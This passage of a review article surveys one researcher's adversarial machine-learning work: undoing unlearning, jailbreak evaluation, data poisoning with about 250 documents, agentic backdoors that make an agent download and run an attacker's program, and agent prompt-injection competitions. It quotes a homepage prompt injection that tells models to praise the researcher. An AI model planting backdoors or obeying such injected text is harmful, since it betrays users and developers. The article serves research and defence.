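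RMU was designed against attackers who can only send prompts, while Łucki and colleagues had full access to the model. They acknowledge this difference, but point out that developers now publish the weights of powerful models, and anyone who downloads one has the same access. RMU's developers had themselves reported that fine-tuning could undo it, but they had used the hazardous texts, not harmless ones. NPO resisted the attacks better than RMU, and Łucki and colleagues took this as a sign that NPO may remove some knowledge, but it also did more damage to general knowledge.

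Correct multiple-choice answers also don't guarantee usable help. Some attacks restored the model's score, but it still could not hold a sensible conversation. The study is strong evidence that developers should not publish a model's weights on the assumption that unlearning has made it safe, but weaker evidence against using unlearning as one of several protections in a model that stays on a company's servers.

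### Copying in ordinary use

A model can also retain text that nobody tried to remove. Researchers already knew that attackers could make chatbots reproduce long passages of their training data, and Rando was a joint first author of one study showing this, at ICLR 2025. Developers had replied that this took deliberate misuse and was otherwise rare. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) checked how often models reproduced training data when users asked for ordinary things such as a tutorial, a film review or a short story.

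They gave 3,696 prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Because the companies do not disclose their training data, the team searched for matches in 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. For each reply they calculated

overlap rate = characters inside a matching string of at least 50 characters / all characters

The average overlap ranged from about 7 percent for Google's Gemini models to just over 15 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing overlapped at least three times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles reached 27 percent. Real conversations from two public collections had similar rates.

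Some overlap is bound to happen by chance, since many 50-character strings are stock phrases. The team therefore ran the same search on texts that people had written after the models' training ended. For stories and explanations, the human texts overlapped far less than the models' texts, and the median human text had no match at all. Human film reviews were an exception, averaging above 7 percent, because of plagiarism. Of the 135 that matched existing text almost entirely, 122 were copies of older reviews. The models' news articles about events from before their training ended had almost twice as much overlap as their articles about later events, which also suggests memorization.

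About 2.5 percent of replies contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000 characters, often computer code. An instruction to avoid existing text cut the average share of matching text for Meta's Llama models from about 16 to 6 percent, but models still occasionally copied 600 characters or more. The 15 percent figure overstates the problem for most users, since much of it is common phrasing. The rare long copies matter more, because a user could publish one without knowing its source.

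### A warning about the field

By early 2025 Rando had helped to break image filters, cloaks, secret-keeping prompts and unlearning. In February he published *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) with Carlini, Tramèr and Jie Zhang, who was also at ETH Zurich. They argue that research on attacks and defences made slow progress even on simple problems and has since moved to language models, where the problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

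Their comparison of jailbreaks with adversarial images makes the argument concrete. Suppose a classifier f should give an image x the label y. An attacker who adds a change δ wins if

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with no pixel value changed by more than 8/255

Everyone can agree on whether the attack worked. The limit on δ keeps the picture looking the same and lets researchers compare defences fairly. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the error and use the result to build a strong attack, so a defender can test against something close to the worst case.

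A jailbreak has no such definition. It succeeds if the reply is harmful, but "harmful" has no formal meaning, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge. That judge can be wrong or can be fooled. A defence that used the same judge to block bad replies would get a perfect score whatever it let through. The input also has no natural limit, because a harmful reply is unacceptable after any prompt, whether a role-play or a very long conversation. Text changes in whole tokens, which makes the search for strong attacks inefficient. Rando and colleagues noted that people still found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. Companies also update their chatbots without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat a test.

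The older problem remains open. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a decade in which researchers proposed defences for image classifiers and others broke them, including all 13 tested in one evaluation. The defences that survive are costly or protect only against very small changes. In a talk quoted by Willison (2024), Carlini had already said that the field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very little progress on "this one small problem".

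The newer problem need not go as badly, because a chatbot can refuse whenever it is in doubt, whereas a classifier has to label every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues answer that dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, for instance by splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. Other critics say that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security, or that several imperfect safeguards together may be enough. Rando and colleagues reply to the argument about safeguards that complex, secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test.

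The best-supported objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but say the worst case has barely improved. Later test results are mixed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no general jailbreak that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000. An attacker could break either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300.

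A hundredfold difference under identical conditions is progress, and the effort needed to break a model is a usable measure even without a formal definition of harm. But the progress is narrow. According to the FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the same model took about five hours to break on certain biological requests and about ten minutes in other harmful categories. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found failures in every category it tested, using an automated attacker and no human expert. The study counted individual failures, while FAR.AI looked for reliable jailbreaks, so Fable 5 could do well in one test and badly in the other.

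The warning was therefore too pessimistic about the few dangers on which companies have concentrated, but it still applies to the rest. Its point about evaluation has held up better. Carlini and Tramèr returned to it with Nasr and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which used stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, to get past protections against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In 2026, a paper with nearly the same abstract as the 2025 warning appeared at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, under the blunter title *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

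Rando and colleagues asked researchers to say whether a paper demonstrates a real danger or tries to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. They argued that scientific work should start with smaller, precisely defined problems, because a field that cannot solve those has little hope of solving larger ones.

In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, Rando writes that AI may become more intelligent than people and could improve everyone's lives, but that controlling it may be one of the hardest problems of the coming decades. He also fears that people will gradually lose power by relying on AI too much. He writes that proper tests of safety measures will matter more as AI grows more capable. But the position paper argues that nobody yet has a dependable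 way to find a language model's worst case, which would make such tests harder.

### Can a model do the attacker's work?

If people are slow to test defences properly, AI might do it instead, either for them or for an attacker. In March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues introduced *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures whether language models can break defences against adversarial images on their own. They chose a task that machine-learning security researchers do, so a model that solved it would be producing research results.

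The team began with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 suitable defences with published code. Most of the code no longer ran, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The team added 24 defences from a self-study course, whose authors had rewritten them to be easy to analyse. A defence counted as broken if the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

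| Model | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2025) | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2025) | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 (July 2025) | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined (July 2025) | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the March models on the exercises, but the newer 3.7 broke almost twice as many real defences, so a test made only of exercises would have ranked them in the wrong order. Most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures came before it could attack. It got only 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, prepared 22 of those for an attack, and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow. The low scores therefore reflect trouble with old, untidy research code as much as a lack of skill in attacking.

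Coding skill improved fastest, which probably helps explain the rise within four months that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported in the conference version. All these figures come from models that are now several generations old, so current models may be able to do more. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code look for new ways to attack language models. The algorithms it found clearly outperformed more than 30 existing methods in tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection. This weakens the position paper's claim that automated attacks lag behind human ones, although *Claudini* compared its algorithms with other algorithms, not with skilled people.

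## Work at Anthropic since 2025

Rando joined Anthropic between February and October 2025. He listed only ETH Zurich as his affiliation on the warning about the field that he and colleagues published in February, but both Anthropic and ETH Zurich on a poisoning study that October. He calls himself a safety researcher and lists his interests as data poisoning of the most capable models, large-scale red-teaming, models' growing ability to carry out attacks themselves, and the security of agents.

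It is less clear whether he has finished his doctorate, and none of the records described here shows that he has. A copy of his homepage from April 2026 still described him as finishing it, but the newest paper on that page dates from mid-2025, so the text may have been out of date. In early 2026 Tramèr still listed him under the current members of his group, with an arrow pointing to Anthropic. ETH Zurich's list of his publications, *Javier Rando Ramirez*, had eight entries and no thesis in March 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list also lacks several of his best-known papers, including the one on poisoned pretraining. By October 2026 his papers gave Anthropic as his only affiliation.

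He has kept some ties to Switzerland. He wrote *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (January 2026) with Evžen Wybitul, Tramèr and Stanislav Fort. It examines how early in a model's processing its internal representations of words and pictures begin to match. The ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers, also lists him as one of many co-authors on *Apertus* (2026), which describes an open language model from Switzerland, though the archive has not verified his author page.

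### A near-constant number of documents

Rando's poisoning study at Meta had left open whether an attacker needs a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. The difference matters because developers train larger models on more text, commonly about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal. If an attacker needed a constant share, they would have to plant more documents to poison a larger model.

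Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, with the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time. Anthropic collaborated on the work with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Four of the 13 authors were core contributors: Alexandra Souly, Rando, Ed Chapman and Xander Davies. Chapman and Davies ran the early experiments that suggested the hypothesis. Rando designed and ran the main test of it, with advice from Erik Jones and from Nicholas Carlini, who had also moved to Anthropic.

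Rando trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on double the usual amount of text. He trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was the simplest one from the Meta study, denial of service, which makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. One reason for choosing it was that researchers can measure gibberish directly in a pretrained model, but can measure a jailbreak backdoor only after the model has learned to refuse.

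The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long. For the largest model,

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

At the 0.1 percent rate used in the main Meta experiments, the attacker would need 260 million tokens, more than 600 times as many. The table shows the same calculation for all four sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
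|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

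With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and the final rise in perplexity was well above the threshold. In Anthropic's charts, the rise was about 240 for the smallest model and mostly between 400 and 500 for the other three. The effect of 250 documents was therefore not quite constant, but it was weakest in the smallest model, which had the highest share of poison in its data. With 500 documents, the final rise was similar at all four sizes, between about 355 and 460.

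In the main comparison, larger models were trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, which might offset the dilution. Runs with half and double the usual text separated these effects by keeping the model the same. The 600-million-parameter model acquired the backdoor after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents with all three amounts of text. The largest dataset was four times the size of the smallest, so dilution had little effect even without a larger model to offset it.

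### Other backdoors and other stages of training

Souly and colleagues then tested whether the pattern held for attacks that didn't produce gibberish. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into one batch (the group of examples a model learns from in a single step), perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data.

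This experiment also suggested a possible defence, because the German backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The rate depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, but they had only three such cases and did not try to explain the differences.

The most harmful backdoor in the study came from fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000, and the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger. The team found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

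Rando's first doctoral paper had judged poisoning by a malicious rater impractical at a large company, because the rater would have to poison 5 percent of a very large number of comparisons. If the number of poisoned comparisons matters there too, rather than the percentage, the roughly 2,100 that worked in that experiment might be enough at any scale. Souly and colleagues did not test RLHF, so this is a conjecture, but it removes one reason to think a large company is safe.

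### How much the result proves

UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* presents the study as a sign that poisoning may be easier than people had believed. The evidence is strong for the attacks tested, because the study included three runs of every combination, covered a twentyfold range of model sizes and showed the same pattern at two stages of training. But gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

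The team also did not post-train its poisoned pretrained models, so it did not show that the backdoor would persist in a finished chatbot. The Meta study gives some reason to expect that it could, because a denial-of-service backdoor in that study survived post-training when 0.001 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned. For 100 billion tokens, that is a million poisoned tokens, a little over twice the amount in 250 documents.

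Anthropic also defended publishing the result. It argued that attackers gain little from knowing the number, since their main difficulty is getting any of their text into a company's training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make that page longer. It also argued that poisoning favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Artists who cloak their pictures are at the same disadvantage as the attacker, since they also have to commit first.

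The argument about order is sound, but the defender has a great deal to inspect. If every document in the largest dataset were as long as a poisoned one, 250 poisoned documents would be hidden among about 155 million. A filter could spot pages of random tokens, but it would have much more trouble with poison written in normal prose. Getting text into the data may also be easier than Anthropic suggested. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites a 2026 study by Victoria Graf and others, who found that poisoned content can get through realistic systems for collecting web text.

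A later paper, *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), describes an attack that passes a trait from one model to another through training examples. The strength of this attack depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, rather than on their number alone. The role of the trigger may explain why attacks differ in this way. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it cannot teach the model a different response to it, however much clean text there is. But every clean example can weaken a trait that is supposed to appear in ordinary conversation.

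Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating, each with a prompt that made passing a grading script the only goal. Training on these examples alone left the rate of misaligned answers about the same, at 7 percent. When clean examples with a normal prompt made up four-fifths of the data, the rate rose to 16 percent with the cheating prompt present and did not change without it.

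They explain this with a simple regression, which in outline looks like this:

trait = a · task + b · trigger

In the poisoned examples the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data determine only the sum of their effects, a and b, and training tends to link the trait to the task. Clean examples show the task without the trait. Adding them pushes a towards zero and links the trait to the trigger instead, so the trigger also works outside the original task. Clarke and colleagues demonstrated this only in small models and on datasets they had built for the purpose. The finding is consistent with the 250-document result, where clean data made little difference either way, but it means that a developer who tests one batch of data by itself can wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

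Defenders have made some progress on finding such poison. In November 2026, *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, presented a method that identified the hidden trait in the *Phantom Transfer* datasets without a description of what to look for.

### Fellows, and a backdoor that acts

Rando also supervises newer researchers. He offers on his homepage to take on fellows throughout the year from Anthropic's programme and from MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. He has also published advice for students and mentors on running research projects.

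*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* examined whether poisoned pretraining can make an agent carry out a harmful action, a question the 250-document study had left open. Four Anthropic fellows, led by Xinyan Hu and Pingbang Hu, did the work. Rando advised them together with Yiming Zhang, his former Meta collaborator, and Matthew Jagielski, both of whom are now also at Anthropic.

The fellows pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then post-trained each model, using only clean data, to operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker, who could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

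They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing the name Anthropic, which could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
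|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

Counting 32 tries makes these figures look high. A prompt on which the agent issues the command with probability p in each try counts as a success with probability

1 − (1 − p)³²

so an average success rate of only about 8 percent per try could produce the figure of 92.7. The fellows justify the measure on the ground that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attack that gives control of a computer.

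Post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the rate was 92.0 percent after the first stage of post-training and 92.7 percent after the last. A developer would not have noticed anything in normal tests, because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of tries on prompts without the trigger.

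The form of the poison mattered more than anything else the fellows varied. When they used imitation chat transcripts, as the Meta study had, the largest model reached only 3.2 percent with the ordinary trigger and zero with the rare one. The high figures in the table come from documents that stated the connection between trigger and command in normal prose. The fellows suggest that a model learns a habit from transcripts, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, but learns something more like a fact from prose, which the later training doesn't correct. If they are right, the jailbreak at Meta may have failed partly because of the form of the poison, so its failure is less reassuring than it first seemed. Prose is also harder to filter because it has no fixed format to search for.

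The attack became much weaker with less poison. The fellows lowered the rate for the rare trigger to 0.0005 percent, which was 2,500 short documents or about 500,000 tokens, roughly as much text as the 250 documents of the earlier study. The agent then issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts in 32 tries, compared with 20 percent in the corresponding run at 0.1 percent. The exact figure means little, because it comes from a single training run and an intermediate rate had given an even lower one. But the comparison supports Anthropic's caution in 2025, because an amount of text that is ample for gibberish was barely enough for a more complex behaviour. Since all the models trained on the same amount of text, the study cannot show whether this harder attack also depends on a fixed number of documents.

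The rise with model size is the more worrying result, because the largest model tested is far smaller than commercial ones and the rates showed no sign of levelling off. The fellows conclude that developers cannot count on clean data and should check an agent's actions before it takes them, for example by isolating it from the rest of the computer or asking a person to confirm risky commands.

### Attacks on agents in use

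Such checks are also useful against prompt injection, which requires no access to training data. Rando has a joke about prompt injection on his homepage, under the heading "For Language Models". It says that people often call him the best researcher of all time, that he is so brilliant his head looks like a light bulb, and that he should always be the recommended candidate for a job in AI. He asks visitors to tell him if they get a model to do something funny with it.

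The results of a public competition to attack AI agents appeared in March 2026, with Rando as one of many authors. According to OATML, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models working as agents. The agents called software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful without the user noticing, because a user who sees nothing wrong is likely to accept the result.

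The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against the most resistant model to 8.5 percent against the least resistant. This seventeenfold difference shows that some developers had done better than others, which is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic reading of the 2025 position paper.

The same figures also support a narrower claim in that paper, that defences had improved much more against typical attacks than in the worst case. No model stopped every attack, and a low success rate per attempt doesn't protect against attackers who keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 8 tries against the weakest model and about 140 against the strongest. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they might need fewer. Someone who puts hidden instructions on a page that thousands of agents read would get far more than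 140 tries.
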